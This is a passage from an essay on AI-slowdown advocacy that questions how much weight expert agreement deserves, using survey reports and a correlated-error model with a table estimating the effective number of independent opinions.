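Outsiders offer some support. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2024 both the American public and AI experts worried that regulation would fall short. But someone can favour a slowdown and still think that campaigners will fail to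 get one, or that the next million dollars would do more good in technical research. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that safety research deserved higher priority.

Campaigners for a government-enforced slowdown of AI have no track record to check, because no such slowdown has happened. Even if one did, nobody could observe the same years without it. Campaigners could publish forecasts of intermediate steps, such as whether a law will pass or whether companies will evade it, and a run of failures would count against their judgement. A run of successes would show that they can get laws passed, but not that the laws help.

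Prominent people argue about the claim freely, as the dispute over *Against SURA* showed, but an employee of a campaign group who came to doubt its plan would have more to lose. Neither essay prize addressed this problem, since both concerned when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Nobody offered $1.5 million for the best essay arguing that a favoured policy was a waste of effort, although a funder could learn more from such an essay than from another estimate of the danger.

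### Counting the opinions

The effective number of opinions depends on ρ, the correlation between people's errors. In the simplest model, each person's error has a part everyone shares and a part of their own, and ρ is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. This means ρ can be guessed from the causes of shared error. The figures below are for 50 people who agree, and every input is an assumption.

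| Source of shared error | AI would advance faster than expected | Campaigning for a slowdown is best |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence and methods | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Same authorities | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Funders and employers choosing who takes part | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **ρ** | **0.30** | **0.60** |
| **Effective number of opinions** | **3.2** | **1.6** |
| Range if ρ is off by half (first claim) or a third (second claim) | 2.2 to 6.0 | 1.2 to 2.4 |

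The figures in the first column are lower than those in the second because public measurements regularly exposed people's mistakes, so people had less need to rely on authorities. In the second column, people can't learn from results and have to rely more on other people's judgement. The ranges overlap slightly, and with different guesses they could overlap a good deal.

Both numbers are small, but the first is now mostly of historical interest, because anyone can compare the forecasts with the benchmarks. For the second claim, people's judgement is nearly the only evidence, and the count doesn't measure how good that judgement is.

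If each effective opinion came from someone who is right 70% of the time, agreement among 1.6 such opinions would multiply the odds of the claim by about 3.9, raising its probability from 50% to 80%. But people usually become that reliable by finding out when they are wrong, and nobody has yet had that chance with a slowdown. If they are right only 55% of the time, the same agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and raises the probability from 50% to 58%. Agreement among fifty fully independent people would be much stronger evidence at either level of accuracy, but it would not change the odds if each person were right only half the time.
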